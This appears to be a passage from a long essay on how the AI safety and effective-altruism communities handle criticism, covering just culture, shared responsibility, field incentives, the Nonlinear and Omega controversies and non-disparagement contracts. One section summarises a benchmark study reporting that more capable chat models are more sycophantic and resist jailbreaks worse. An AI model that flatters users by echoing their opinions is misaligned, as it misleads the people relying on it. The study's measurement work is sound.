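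The main argument for a just culture is that people hide mistakes when they expect punishment, so nobody learns from them. *Assessment of nurse's perceived just culture* (2023) notes that front-line health staff are reluctant to report errors because they fear blame and doubt that a report will change anything. Kumah writes that hospitals where reporting rose significantly after they adopted a just culture often credit strong leadership, training and consistent policies. But Kumah gives no figures, and hospitals where nothing changed have less reason to publicise it. *Changes in Nursing Practice Among Clinical Nurses* (2025) found that nurses in established just cultures made fewer defensive changes to their work after an incident. This is encouraging, but the finding is not about reporting, and those hospitals may be better in other ways too. Overall, there is stronger evidence that fear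 suppresses reporting than that a just culture solves the problem.

The closest thing AI safety has to an incident report is a retrospective, and few influential people have written one. Fear may be part of the reason, but many also don't think there was an incident to report. Everyone in a hospital agrees that giving a patient the wrong drug was a mistake, whereas Christiano still thought in 2023 that working on RLHF had been right. By Kumah's definition, someone who weighed the risk and honestly thought the benefits were larger wasn't reckless, even if they were badly wrong. Someone would be reckless if they privately expected a project to do more harm than good and kept going because the work was exciting.

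Much of what Ngo complains about looks more like at-risk behaviour. People accepted a colleague's safety argument without asking to see it written down, and everyone around them did the same. Kumah would respond with coaching, but the AI safety community lacks the managers who can coach staff and rewrite procedures in a hospital.

### Young's shared responsibility

The political philosopher Iris Marion Young developed an account of responsibility for situations like this. Her best-known example is the clothing trade. A shopper who buys a cheap shirt breaks no rule and means no harm, but millions of such purchases help keep sweatshops in business. Young thought the usual model of responsibility, which involves finding who did wrong in the past, works for a factory owner who abuses workers but not for the shopper. In her "social connection model", everyone whose actions contribute to an unjust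 structure shares a responsibility to help change it. This responsibility is about future action and doesn't imply blame, and people can meet it only by acting together. How much each person should do depends partly on their power over the structure and how much they gain from it.

Young's model avoids the problem of many hands because nobody has to work out each person's share of the harm before asking them to act. A forum moderator, a careers adviser and a safety researcher at Anthropic may all have helped to make lab jobs respectable. If that did harm, one can ask all three to help change it without deciding how much each is to blame for ChatGPT.

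Ngo asks for something similar. He wants individual readers to demand honest public conversations about what happened, and to use what they learn when deciding whom to work for, fund and associate with. He doesn't want a central tribunal, because he thinks the community has no institution reliable enough to run one. Unlike Young's model, his proposal also involves examining past conduct and penalising people by refusing to work with them.

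Martha Nussbaum, in her foreword to Young's *Responsibility for Justice* (2011), objected that Young is too lenient. If people have a duty to help change something and do nothing for years, it seems fair to blame them for that. In AI safety, this would make a researcher who read the criticism in 2026 and ignored it more blameworthy than one who had never come across it. It wouldn't count against Sam Marks, who read it, replied at length and kept his job at Anthropic. Young's model applies only if the structure is harmful, and Marks doesn't think Ngo has shown that it is.

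### What the field rewards

Jan Kulveit thinks people keep making the same choices because the community gives credit for the wrong things. He cited his own group's restraint, which went unrewarded, Kokotajlo's fame, and Ngo himself, whom readers notice partly because he worked at DeepMind and OpenAI. So people who look for examples of integrity mostly find those who first took jobs at AI labs. Kulveit would rather fix the incentives than ask people to sacrifice themselves, which he doubts most can keep doing in a healthy way.

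One commenter saw no sacrifice in forgoing a capabilities job that would probably pay ten times as much, because they wanted to stay alive far more than they wanted a few million dollars. Kulveit replied that he knew perhaps tens of people who could reason like this sensibly. In others, he thought, fear of extinction tends to overrule every other wish, much as fear of hell makes some people avoid sex. He didn't think this was a good state of mind for conceptual research.

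Ngo agreed with most of Kulveit's description, but he expects small groups that do give credit for restraint to achieve more in the long run. He is content for them to stay small and exclude people who can't sustain the sacrifice. He said he was trying to improve "the peak" more than "the mean". He also thought LessWrong rewarded many kinds of good writing whoever wrote it, and remembered an experiment in which Duncan Sabien had posted there under another name. But he conceded that Ben Hoffman's experience was some evidence for Kulveit's view, since Hoffman had made the case against OpenAI in 2017 and the wider community has taken little notice of him.

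A reader asked why Ngo didn't accept that the incentives were another problem to solve. Ngo answered that he wasn't trying to turn the whole community around, and that the early rationalists had also been a small group whose influence grew very fast. That is a reasonable plan for starting a new research community, but it doesn't solve Kulveit's problem, because the labs can keep hiring from everyone else.

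People in the thread also disagreed about what the incentives are. One commenter wrote that early lab employees seemed to get much more respect than people from MIRI, and that nobody was offering podcasts or talks to Scott Garrabrant, a theorist the commenter admired. Habryka replied that in his circle a lab job badly hurt someone's reputation, especially if they had worked on capabilities. He said he was much more likely to invite Garrabrant to a private event than a former lab employee.

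The first commenter had searched YouTube and found a couple of talks by Garrabrant and a great many videos of Ngo. Another researcher, who had turned down a lot of invitations to speak, pointed out that the difference might only reflect taste. Somebody else suggested that both accounts were true, but of different places. Around LessWrong and MIRI, a lab job counts against people, but in the broader professional world of effective altruism, lab employees look like the experts and have a lot of money.

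If so, the second group probably matters more to someone looking for work. One commenter expected its influence to grow. They thought that if Anthropic gave away $5 billion next year, the money would go to people who already had status or had courted the company, and that new graduates would follow because they need jobs.

### Seventeen insiders on the movement's mistakes

Impressions from a comment thread are weak evidence about a whole field. In 2024 Euan McLean collected views more systematically by interviewing 17 AI safety experts. Among other questions, he asked each whether the community had made or was making any big mistakes. The interviews were loosely structured, and he grouped the answers himself.

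| Mistake | Interviewees who raised it |
|---|---|
| Relying too much on certain theoretical arguments | 9 |
| Being too insular | 8 |
| Communicating badly with outsiders | 6 |
| Contributing to the founding of OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepMind | 5 |
| Deferring too much to a few leading thinkers | 4 |
| Being too close to the big AI companies | 3 |
| Neglecting the public and government | 3 |
| Calling for a pause | 3 |

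These are minimum figures. McLean warned that the sample was not representative, and that people may have thought something was a mistake without mentioning it, since not every subject came up in every interview. Only three people complained that the community was too close to the AI companies, a complaint that became central in 2026, but some of the other 14 may have agreed.

Some of the criticisms conflict. Four interviewees thought that some voices in AI safety were too extreme or weird, while David Krueger thought people were too scared to use sensational language. Evan Hubinger defended MIRI's theoretical work by arguing that researchers had no capable general-purpose models to experiment on at the time. A reader replied that they could have begun some experiments years earlier, such as looking for ways to beat strong Go programs.

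Ngo, one of the 17, told McLean in 2024 that AI safety was too power-seeking in its structure. His examples included raising lots of money, seeking influence in companies and governments, keeping information secret and recruiting high-school students. Two years later he made a similar complaint with names and dates. The 2024 version couldn't hurt anyone's reputation, but it gave no particular person a reason to answer it, and readers couldn't check whether he was right.

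### What safety benchmarks measure

In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) produced field-level evidence that readers can check. They examined whether common safety benchmarks measure anything beyond a model's general ability. They tested 26 chat models on 12 ordinary benchmarks, in areas such as mathematics, medicine and common sense, and combined each model's results into one capability score. They weighted the benchmarks to separate the models as much as possible, and the resulting score accounted for about 71% of the variation between them.

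They then ranked the models by capability and by each safety benchmark, and calculated how closely the rankings agreed. A correlation of 1 means the order is identical, and −1 means it is exactly reversed. Ordinary capability benchmarks correlated with one another at about 0.68 on average, and the researchers counted anything below 0.4 as low. On every safety benchmark, a higher score means a safer model.

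| Benchmark | Purpose | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | Experiments on supervising AI, using long texts | 0.89 |
| ETHICS | Knowledge of everyday morality | 0.82 |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 0.81 |
| MT-Bench | Giving answers that people prefer | 0.79 |
| Discrim-Eval | Treating groups equally in decisions | 0.33 |
| Human-written jailbreaks | Resisting attempts to get around safeguards | −0.31 |
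| Sycophancy | Not just repeating the user's opinion | −0.67 |
| WMDP (biosecurity) | Lacking knowledge useful for biological weapons | −0.88 |

About half of the benchmarks, including the first four here, were closely tied to capability. Ren and colleagues call it "safetywashing" when a lab presents a larger model's higher scores on these as progress on safety. On some of the others, more capable models did worse, agreeing with users more and knowing more that could help someone make a weapon. These results suggest that people can still measure some kinds of safety separately from capability, although Ngo wrote that the distinction between alignment and capabilities research had lost most of its meaning.

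A benchmark with a high correlation can still be useful. Researchers can compare two ways of supervising the same model, so that any improvement can't come from a larger model. Ren and colleagues reply that people tend to drop such precautions once a benchmark becomes popular. They also suggest that safetywashing happens because people assume that anything by a well-known safety researcher is safety work, companies want good publicity, and researchers want grants. These claims are plausible, but correlations between test scores can't confirm them or show whether anyone meant to mislead.

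The paper criticises work by one of its own authors. Dan Hendrycks, who is listed last, had led the work on ETHICS, which turned out to correlate with capability more closely than most capability benchmarks correlate with each other. The paper also criticises Google DeepMind by name for reporting results on one part of a bias benchmark as evidence of safety, although the benchmark's creators had included that part only as a comparison. DeepMind could respond by correcting or defending its claim. Nobody has to admit a mistake to follow the main recommendation, which is only that people who create a safety benchmark should publish its correlation with capability.

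The figures are now old. They come from models including Llama 3 and Mixtral, which were new in 2024, and a reader of Ngo's essay asked for data on models from 2025 and 2026. Ren and colleagues thought some older benchmarks might once have measured something distinct but stopped doing so as models improved. The same may have happened to other benchmarks since.

### Charges that nobody can answer

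A complaint about "the EAs" is much harder to answer than one about a benchmark. The commenter under Christiano's announcement who objected to attacks on this "nebulous outgroup" said they were getting a lot of votes on LessWrong and very little pushback. The worst of them compared the group unfavourably with a five-year-old. It also did not make clear why, if people should obviously spread important truths, a researcher should not join OpenAI to study whether AI can improve itself and then publish the findings. Still, the commenter accepted that coalitions sometimes break down and that it can be good to say so.

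The objection then applied to a participant who thought they were on the same side and couldn't see what they had done wrong. They had been replying to posts on X in which Yudkowsky had already distinguished rationalists from effective altruists, and had partly been trying to push back.

Nobody can answer for effective altruists as a whole, because the movement has no membership list. One critic of the community's incentives traced the trouble back to this, and blamed the founders of effective altruism and LessWrong for believing that a social movement without boundaries or structure could defend its original values. As with Reason's latent conditions, this complaint about a system led back to a few people who had designed it, so there are at least particular people who could answer it.

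A critic can also give a group a way to answer a charge by saying what would refute it. Ngo wrote in August 2026 that not one Anthropic employee had publicly resigned over the company's decision to start pushing the frontier of capabilities. Naming one employee who had would have disproved this. Jacob Coxon resigned publicly a few weeks later, so anyone repeating the claim now would have to consider whether he counts.

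### Who counts as an AI safety person

Ngo also wrote that "AI safety people" had been seeking out the investments that accelerate AI most. His example was Leopold Aschenbrenner's fund, Situational Awareness, which had just invested $400 million to relieve a shortage in chip production. At least two readers didn't think the fund should be counted among "AI safety people". One argued that Aschenbrenner openly favours a race, so his investments can't show that attempts to prevent one had backfired, and asked Ngo to write "some AI safety people" instead.

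Another commenter pointed out that Carl Shulman, who worked at MIRI from 2010 to 2013, is the fund's research director and helps manage its investments. Ngo added that Aschenbrenner had been on OpenAI's superalignment team, had argued actively for safety there, was close to the circle around Karnofsky and Amodei, and had married Amodei's chief of staff. Ngo thought this made the fund's leaders very central examples of safety people. The reader who had objected hadn't known about Shulman's role and moved towards Ngo's position, but still thought it was somewhat misleading to group the fund's leaders with people who oppose acceleration. The reader suggested that if Shulman had helped found the field, perhaps its members had never shared one aim.

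Who should count as a member of the AI safety community depends on the criticism. Ngo says that people in AI safety produced the opposite of what they wanted, so he has to show what they wanted. Someone who wanted a race and got one isn't an example of that failure. The fund is better evidence for a different criticism, that the community trains people, vouches for them and gives them influence, which some of them then use to speed up AI. For that criticism, it is enough that Shulman and Aschenbrenner built their reputations in AI safety. Aschenbrenner's marriage is weak evidence for either criticism.

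### Inferring members' motives from leaders'

An account of a whole field's reasoning can miss some of the people in it. A researcher from OpenAI's reinforcement learning team, for example, didn't recognise their own reasoning in Ngo's essay. They had studied how models exploit flaws in the measures developers train them on, and hadn't worked on WebGPT or ChatGPT. They no longer believe that studying these flaws helps much with alignment, but they are confident their work did nothing for capabilities.

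They had also pressed EleutherAI, an open-source research group, not to publicise chain-of-thought prompting, which gets better answers by having a model write out its reasoning first. Ngo's essay praises Janus, a pseudonymous researcher, for similar restraint about the same technique, and remarks that outsiders with few resources are the ones who make such sacrifices. The person who had pressed EleutherAI had made the same sacrifice despite having worked at a frontier lab. But they weren't sure that keeping quiet had made any difference or that they would do it again, so they didn't think their own case was strong evidence for Ngo's advice.

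A commenter from outside the field gave a reason to expect many exceptions like this. Competitive fields tend to promote people who want power, so most leaders may want it even if most members don't. Suppose that 100 of a field's 1,000 researchers mainly want power. If 12 of them become leaders, along with 8 of the other 900, then 60% of the leaders mainly want power, compared with 10% of the field. Most of Ngo's evidence is about leaders, so it is a poor guide to everyone else. The commenter thought the same process might hide the kind of unconventional research Ngo wants, because prominent institutions don't notice it. A decent person who understands this process may also seek power to keep it from someone worse, so wanting power isn't clear evidence of bad motives.

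In the same essay, Ngo says we should assume that almost every capabilities researcher mainly follows local incentives and can't seriously consider an unconventional strategy. He uses this to explain why he expects more of alignment researchers, whom he considers unusually earnest about their effect on the world. But he presents no evidence about capabilities researchers as a group, and any of them could object just as the researcher at OpenAI did.

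### The safety banner

Good work in a field may also help bad work that shares its label. Ngo concluded while writing his essay that people should give up "alignment research" as a rallying cry. He thinks "AI safety" is even worse, and is now useful mainly for describing a social group. In his story about peace campaigners who join weapons laboratories, the campaign eventually can no longer act, because nobody can tell who sincerely wants peace, who is rationalising and who is lying. Whenever the campaigners try to agree on what they endorse, those who are rationalising or lying confuse the matter.

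Marks summarised Ngo as arguing that good research makes the label more respectable, and gave an example. A recruiter at an AI company could tell candidates that taking a job Marks thinks is bad for the world would indirectly support his research. People already in such jobs could use the same excuse. On this view, Marks might do some good by publicly giving up the label, however valuable his work is.

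Marks thought this made a lot of sense, but his policy was to write publicly about subjects he knows well and not to denounce or cheer for groups. He wanted readers to take his words at face value, not as moves in a power struggle, and he thought people were too easily drawn into such fights. He still gave some advice that partly answered the worry about recruiters using his name. He wrote that helping a favourite AI developer go faster is very unlikely to be the best way to improve the world, and he recommended several independent and government organisations as well as the labs' safety teams. He also warned that staff at AI companies might exaggerate the good a recruit could do, and advised candidates to talk to thoughtful people outside the company first.

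Ngo agreed that arguments over labels are often too tempting. He said that telling people to drop a label doesn't address what let the companies take it over, which he thinks was easily corrupted reasoning and a dislike of conflict. But he left Constellation a few weeks later over its strategy, so he evidently thinks leaving a group publicly can do some good.

Neither had evidence of how much the label helps AI companies recruit. Ren and colleagues suggest that people accept research as safety work because of who did it. If true, that would support Marks's version of the argument, but they didn't test it. A researcher could test it by showing reviewers the same paper with and without a well-known safety team's name on it. The companies could also ask new capabilities staff whether the safety research influenced their decision to join.

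## Fair procedure and the cost of speaking

Marks and Ngo could argue as equals because they were in the same thread and could answer each other. Other people who are criticised first hear of it after their colleagues have read it. Critics can prevent this by giving the target notice and checking facts with them, but that takes time, and some critics would rather stay silent than do it.

### Whether to warn the person first

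In 2025 the EA Forum's moderators asked critics, in almost all cases, to contact the people whose work they criticise before posting. Their main reason was that the critic may have misunderstood the work. They also recommended giving the person criticised a right of reply, which is a chance to answer before or alongside publication, because many readers who see a criticism never come back for the answer.

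The moderators' advice is optional, and they changed "norm" to "practice" in parts of their text to make that clear. They don't ban people or hide posts for ignoring it. The advice doesn't apply to most comments, and critics may skip it if following it would stop them from posting at all. One reader thought this exception was hard to use because a critic who invokes it looks lazy.

Jeff Kaufman's *Run Posts By Orgs* (2023) argues for showing drafts to organisations. Staff who get no warning of a post must either drop their other work to reply immediately or reply late, when most readers have moved on. They also often know details that an outsider doesn't. Kaufman grants that surprise would help a critic who wanted to win a fight, but he thinks people in the same community are trying to help each other find the truth. A commenter replied that community members sometimes are fighting, over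 methods, values or power, and that a healthy community needs some of this conflict.

Kaufman makes an exception for critics who fear retaliation or have had a bad experience with the organisation. Another commenter would go further and warn only organisations that had earned it. They would warn the charity evaluator GiveWell, which had answered past critics with detailed technical replies and cash prizes, but not the Centre for Effective Altruism, which they said had broken a critic's request for confidentiality in order to prepare a hostile response. Newcomers wouldn't know this history, so they could easily trust the wrong organisation.

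In *Arguing without warning*, the pseudonymous blogger dynomight rejects any duty to warn people before criticising their work. dynomight argues that careful criticism is already scarce because it brings little glory, and that such a duty would make it scarcer. When a writer resolves a critic's doubt by email, other readers with the same doubt don't see the answer. dynomight also thinks most people don't welcome questions, and reports writing several times to researchers who had left some results out of a paper and getting no reply. The post suggests deliberately not warning friends, to establish that warning isn't required. The statistician Andrew Gelman usually doesn't contact authors either. He thinks anyone may discuss published work in public, and he finds that authors dislike admitting errors and that the conversation becomes awkward (Gelman, 2017).

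Much of this disagreement comes from having different targets of criticism in mind. Gelman and dynomight are mostly thinking of published arguments, which the critic and the reader can both see, while Kaufman is thinking of organisations, where much of the evidence is not public. Lizka Vaintrob makes this distinction in *Productive criticism* (2023), a guide for EA Forum users, and thinks notice is especially useful for criticism of how an organisation runs or what particular people decided.

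Ngo's essay contains both kinds of criticism. He could quote Christiano's posts on overhangs without asking anyone. But his claim that Amodei had been unwilling to hold back the scaling-laws paper was about events inside OpenAI, and asking someone who had been there might have made the correction unnecessary.

A critic should sometimes warn the subject of a criticism before publishing it, even when all the evidence is public. Suppose a critic recalculates a published estimate of how much good a charity does and gets a far lower figure. Readers can check the sums, but the charity could lose its funding before it can point out a mistake in them.

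### How long to wait and whether to edit

Kaufman thinks that a week's notice is usually enough and that a critic can refuse if the organisation keeps asking for more time. Vaintrob suggests a week or two and warns that long delays can amount to a silent veto. Organisations may need the time to gather facts from several people or to have lawyers review the reply.

Critics have less reason to give advance notice when their target has just made a public announcement. The target should expect responses, and readers care less about a response published eight days later. So Ngo did not need to give Christiano a week's notice before criticising his decision to join OpenAI's board.

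Kaufman thinks critics can publish their drafts unchanged after hearing private objections, and continue the discussion in the comments. Vaintrob is unsure, and suggests that critics tell the organisation in their first message how many rounds of discussion they have time for. A commenter on the guide proposed a stricter rule, that critics may ignore quibbles but should fix clear and significant factual errors. Another commenter corrects plain mistakes and prints the target's remaining counterarguments in boxes within the post, which gives the target the last word.

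These customs put nearly all the extra work on the critic. One commenter objected that a critic might spend 30 hours polishing a draft and then receive new facts that the organisation could have supplied at the start. The commenter wanted organisations to answer questions earlier if they expected to see drafts later. That seems fair, since an organisation that has ignored a critic's emails for a month has little reason to complain that the criticism surprised it.

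### The Nonlinear investigation

The community's most bitter argument about advance notice of criticism concerned an organisation's treatment of its staff rather than AI strategy. In *Sharing Information About Nonlinear* (2023), Ben Pace of Lightcone, which runs LessWrong, reported complaints by two former employees of Nonlinear, a small charity with an incubator for new projects. Under the pseudonyms Alice and Chloe, they described low pay, isolation while travelling and living with the founders, and a fear of retaliation if they spoke out. Nonlinear disputed much of this.

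*Effective Aspersions* (2023), a rebuttal by the pseudonymous writer TracingWoodgrains, gives this timeline. Pace investigated for about six months and agreed a publication date with his sources. Less than a week before that date, he told Nonlinear what he planned to publish. Its founders spoke to him for three hours, called several claims false and asked for a week to assemble evidence. Lightcone refused. The day before publication, Spencer Greenberg, a long-standing member of the community, saw a draft and warned of errors, some of which Pace corrected. Two hours before publication, Greenberg sent messages that contradicted another claim, but Lightcone decided it was too late to change it. Nonlinear had by then threatened to sue for libel.

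Habryka, who runs Lightcone, gave several reasons for not waiting. He thought the sources were most vulnerable while Nonlinear had the draft and the public didn't, because people under pressure can get help more easily once they can point to a public post. He expected another week to take up about 40 hours of work, since nobody can concentrate on anything else with such a post pending. He also thought that small requests for more care add up until nobody investigates anything. He had kept his worries about FTX to himself before it collapsed, and considers this one of the worst mistakes of his career.

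Commenters answered the first two points fairly well. Lightcone could have set a fixed date for Nonlinear's reply and read none of its messages until then. It could also have published at once if anyone had threatened the sources. Habryka replied that Nonlinear had threatened to sue if the post appeared unchanged, so time to prepare a reply would not have satisfied Nonlinear. That is true, but Lightcone could have given Nonlinear the week and still refused to change the post.

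TracingWoodgrains and Habryka then agreed on an anonymised description of the case for experienced journalists to judge. Three journalists answered, two of whom employed TracingWoodgrains. Katie Herzog would have delayed publication to get the facts right. Jesse Singal thought it depended on how good the group's evidence was, and that the group should be able to produce it quickly. Helen Lewis of The Atlantic warned against promising sources a date, because an investigation "isn't done until it's done", but said the extra week was a judgement call. TracingWoodgrains counted all three as disagreeing with Lightcone. Habryka correctly objected that this overstated at least one of the answers. Lewis's warning offers the clearest lesson, because Pace had promised a date before hearing Nonlinear's side and then had to choose between breaking a promise to frightened people and publishing claims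 he had just been told were wrong.

### What to publish and how to correct it

Pace told readers that he had searched for negative information about Nonlinear. He asked them to consider how bad they would expect the results of such a search to be, and to change their minds only as far as his findings were better or worse than that. This reasoning is sound but hard to apply. If hundreds of hours of searching would turn up five serious complaints about a typical small organisation, then finding five about Nonlinear should not change readers' opinion of it, but finding 15 should lower it. Readers did not know the typical number, because hardly anyone had searched for the worst about comparable organisations.

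Critics also differ on how sure they should be before publishing. TracingWoodgrains quotes Pace as inclined to share a terrible accusation that he thinks is 25% likely to be true, and to state that probability, rather than wait until he is 90% sure. If his estimates are accurate, three out of four such accusations will be false. A number might protect readers who are deciding whether to take a job, but it does little for people who are falsely accused, because others will remember the accusation longer than the percentage. TracingWoodgrains also points out that people who repeat a defamatory claim in the United States can be liable for it even if they attribute it to someone else and say they don't believe it.

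The rationalist community had its own, stricter model. When one of its meetup organisers was accused of misconduct, a panel of members adopted the principle that accused people should hear the allegations promptly and be able to present evidence and propose witnesses. The panel's report left out allegations it could not substantiate.

Some errors in Pace's post were easy to avoid. He thought that Nonlinear had employed about seven people and that Alice was the only one to go through its incubator. Nonlinear counted 21 employees and five other incubator participants. These figures hardly matter, but a single email would have settled them. Habryka, however, maintained that most of the claims TracingWoodgrains listed as false were correct.

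Pace did several things well after publication. He logged his edits at the end of the post and linked to Nonlinear's reply when it appeared three months later. He had also disclosed that he would pay Alice and Chloe $5,000 each for their time and courage. Most mainstream American newspapers forbid such payments because they may influence what sources say. A dated note in the original post is the best simple form of correction, since later readers will find it. Ngo's correction about Amodei took this form.

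TracingWoodgrains compared the affair to a mistrial and called for a retraction and an apology, not just corrections. He also argued that Nonlinear's treatment of its staff no longer mattered for the community's purposes. But prosecutors can usually retry a case after a mistrial. A bad procedure is a good reason to distrust its verdict, but someone considering a job at Nonlinear would still want to know how it treats its staff, and several of Pace's interviewees had described similar conditions there.

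Nonlinear's reply created a further problem. It called Pace's post well-intentioned but opened its defence by listing accusations that one of the two former employees had allegedly made against other people. An organisation needs to be able to challenge a witness's reliability, but this witness had far less power than the founders, and she had stayed silent partly because she feared this sort of response. Anyone who offers a right of reply should therefore consider the sources too, and ask for evidence about the events in question before publishing an attack on someone's history.

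### The anonymous critics of Redwood and Conjecture

Earlier in 2023 an anonymous group called Omega began its series *Critiques of prominent AI safety labs* (2023) with a critique of Redwood Research. The group included two technical AI safety researchers, one with more than four years' experience, who believed that signing their names would be "professionally unwise". They showed Redwood a draft, thanked it for corrections and invited it to respond in the comments.

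Omega argued that Redwood lacked senior machine-learning researchers, had produced too little for its money and had wasted time trying to train a language model never to describe injuries, a project that specialists could have told Redwood would fail. Redwood admitted that the project had fallen well short of its goal. These are criticisms of an organisation, but Redwood had about ten researchers, and it is hardly possible to criticise the management of such a small organisation without criticising particular managers. Omega also described the work histories of Redwood's chief executive and technical chief, so anyone could tell whose judgement was in question.

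Omega had a plausible reason to be anonymous. Open Philanthropy had provided $20 million of the roughly $21 million Redwood had received. One of Open Philanthropy's chief executives sat on Redwood's four-person board, and another board member was married to an Open Philanthropy grant-maker. Redwood also ran Constellation, where many Open Philanthropy staff worked. If a critic offended Redwood, people close to Redwood might later judge that critic's applications for grants, office space or jobs.

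*Against Anonymous Hit Pieces*, a reply on the EA Forum, said this was obviously open to abuse. It appealed to a traditional right to face one's accuser and asked Omega to disclose conflicts of interest. Omega had said only that readers shouldn't assume its members were unbiased or had nothing to gain. Members might, for instance, have worked for an organisation competing with Redwood for the same funder's money.

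How much a critic's anonymity matters depends on the claim. Readers can look up grants, publications and board members without knowing who listed them. But Omega also reported that some of its reviewers had seen Redwood's unpublished research and thought it mostly worse than the published work. Readers could not check that, so they needed to know who the reviewers were and what they stood to gain. Anonymous critics could leave such claims out, or ask someone both sides trust to confirm their experience and conflicts of interest. The EA Forum's moderators already offer to approach targets on a critic's behalf, and could probably confirm these details too.

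Sharing the draft didn't catch every mistake. Omega had claimed that Redwood received far more from Open Philanthropy than any other non-profit lab, but a commenter pointed out that OpenAI was a non-profit when it got its $30 million. The post had already taken at least 50 hours to write. Omega said that with more time it would have shown the final version to a few people outside Redwood, and that it planned to do so in future. Outside reviewers are a useful addition because the target of a criticism has little reason to mention errors in its own favour.

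The critique of Conjecture, an AI safety company, was more personal. Omega criticised its chief executive, Connor Leahy, for a lack of rigour and for his part in the formation of Stability AI, which it thought had contributed to racing between developers. One reader thought Omega should have judged the company more by its work. Omega replied that the limited research record of Conjecture's staff and leaders was part of the case, which is reasonable for a young company that has published little. Omega also listed what would improve its opinion of Leahy, such as a solid plan for balancing profit with safety, so he could act on the criticism as well as deny it.

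Habryka disagreed strongly with both critiques but still wanted more like them. In *Omega's Shortform*, he offered feedback on future posts and called the discussion of Leahy's character probably the most important part of the Conjecture piece. After FTX, he thought the community needed more people to examine its prominent members.

### Who can afford to criticise

A wealthy or well-established critic risks much less than a junior researcher. One commenter on Kaufman's post noted that Kaufman knew many leading effective altruists and was married to one, which protected him from most retaliation. In 2023, someone who had worked in grant-making and knew many of the funders personally wrote on the EA Forum that funders still made them nervous. Because there were so few funders and they tended to agree with one another, upsetting one could feel like a lifetime ban from senior jobs in the movement.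 The same writer thought people discussed AI safety strategies and research directions candidly but were much more reluctant to evaluate organisations run by people they met at conferences.

People with inside knowledge have the most to lose by speaking out, so outsiders who know less write more of the criticism. The outsiders make mistakes, and organisations conclude that their critics are ill-informed.

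Departing OpenAI employees faced a more direct threat, because under their contracts they could lose shares they had already earned if they refused to sign a lifelong non-disparagement agreement. Kokotajlo refused, though the shares were worth about 85% of his family's wealth. After Kelsey Piper exposed the terms in May 2024, OpenAI said it would not take back anyone's vested shares, and it released most former employees from their agreements. Anthropic acknowledged that summer that some of its severance agreements had also contained non-disparagement clauses, and said it was removing them. Pace had mentioned in a footnote in September 2023 that both companies used such clauses, so at least some people in the community had heard of them months before the scandal.

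These changes let former employees criticise a company, but they don't let anyone reveal confidential information, which a critic would often need to prove the point. They also don't protect current employees. In June 2024, 13 current and former employees of AI companies published *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, an open letter that asked the companies to give up non-disparagement agreements and stop retaliating against people who raise concerns. Six of the 13 signed anonymously, including all those who still worked at OpenAI.

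A company can also discourage candour without a contract. The former DeepMind employee who said the company advised staff to dismiss existential risk as science fiction didn't mention any threats. But a researcher who answered a journalist honestly would have contradicted the company's official line, and might reasonably have wondered whether that would affect their chances of promotion.

There is little good survey evidence on how many people keep quiet for these reasons. The nervous former grant-maker recommended systematically asking people whom they feel comfortable criticising. The same writer tried a few Twitter polls, but called them hasty and obviously biased because the respondents were the writer's own followers. Hearing few complaints is weak evidence that there are few problems. The writer knew of shared houses that invited victims of sexual abuse to speak up, heard from few,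 and assumed all was well until serious incidents came to light.

Some critics have had better experiences. A philosopher who runs a blog criticising effective altruism wrote that effective altruists often read his work to the end, invited him to their conferences, and were more tolerant of critics than many of his other intellectual communities. He added that he had still sometimes been frightened and didn't want to speak for critics in other positions.

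### The rewards of criticism

Holly Elmore, who later called out a long list of people herself, complained in 2024 that effective altruists treat criticism as good in itself. She thought the movement punished people who built things and left habitual critics alone. Answering critics is painful and takes time, and it feels like important work even when it isn't. Criticism can also discourage founders from applying for grants, a loss that nobody sees. She therefore wanted people to weigh a criticism's expected benefit against the time and harm involved, as they would weigh a charity's benefit against its cost.

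One commenter believed that critics gain social standing faster than people who do things, and then become hard to criticise themselves. Another couldn't think of anyone who had gained prestige in the movement by criticising. A third suspected a selection effect, because people come to a forum to argue and do most of their practical work elsewhere. None of them had figures. Hoffman's experience and Omega's anonymity suggest that criticising powerful organisations is not a reliable route to status, though criticising small ones may be less risky for the critic.

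The commenters who defended criticism mostly thought the movement depended on it. Scientists have peer review and newspapers have fact-checkers, but a claim on the EA Forum may get no scrutiny unless a reader objects. That is a good argument for plenty of criticism, though it doesn't show that people must act on all of it. One commenter suggested asking whether a neutral person would find a criticism stronger than the average one that could be made of a similar project. Every project has faults, so a funder who withdraws whenever somebody finds one will end up funding only projects that nobody has examined.

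### Whether standards should vary with power

Even dynomight is hesitant about harsh criticism between very unequal opponents. If a high-school student wrote a silly article and a *New York Times* columnist spent a whole column demolishing it, the columnist should perhaps have been gentler. But dynomight fears that such exceptions would spread until everyone had to follow them. A commenter on Kaufman's post likewise thought critics should take more care when the target is weaker than they are. Under Elmore's post, someone complained that effective altruists criticise ordinary members far too much and their leaders far too little. This commenter remembered having to answer questions about unlikely harms when applying for a grant from FTX's charitable fund, while FTX was running an enormous fraud.

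A target's power shouldn't change how accurate a critic has to be, because a false claim about Altman misleads readers as much as one about a student. But it does change how much harm an error does and how easily the target can repair it. OpenAI has a communications department and can reach millions of people in an hour. A ten-person charity may have to stop work for a week, and a junior researcher may lose the only grant available. Critics should therefore give small targets more notice and have stronger evidence before making damaging claims about them.

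Powerful targets can also retaliate, which is a reason to give them less warning of criticism. A public argument with a graduate student can still be awkward for a funder, because replying looks like bullying and staying silent looks like conceding. But the funder can turn down the student's next application without explaining why. The former grant-maker observed that this combination of public silence and private power destroys trust. Funders could restore some of it by giving reasons for rejections, or by letting someone outside the organisation review applications from known critics.

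Employees don't always share their employer's power. An engineer at Anthropic works for one of the world's most valuable companies but can't speak for it, and may need permission even to reply. A critic who names the engineer should follow the standards for criticising an individual.

### Standing to blame

Some people respond to criticism by challenging the critic's right to make it. In *Casting the First Stone* (2006), the philosopher G. A. Cohen distinguished two versions of this response. The accused may reply that the critic has done the same thing or worse, or that the critic helped to bring about the thing they condemn. Neither reply shows that the act was acceptable, but Cohen thought people could lose the right to condemn an act even when their judgement of it was correct.

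Patrick Todd, in *A Unified Account of the Moral Standing to Blame* (2019), proposed that critics lack standing for a single reason, which is that they aren't committed to the values they invoke. Hypocrites are the obvious case, since people who keep excusing in themselves what they condemn in others evidently don't care much about those values. On this account, someone who behaved badly can regain standing by coming to care about the value and acting accordingly.

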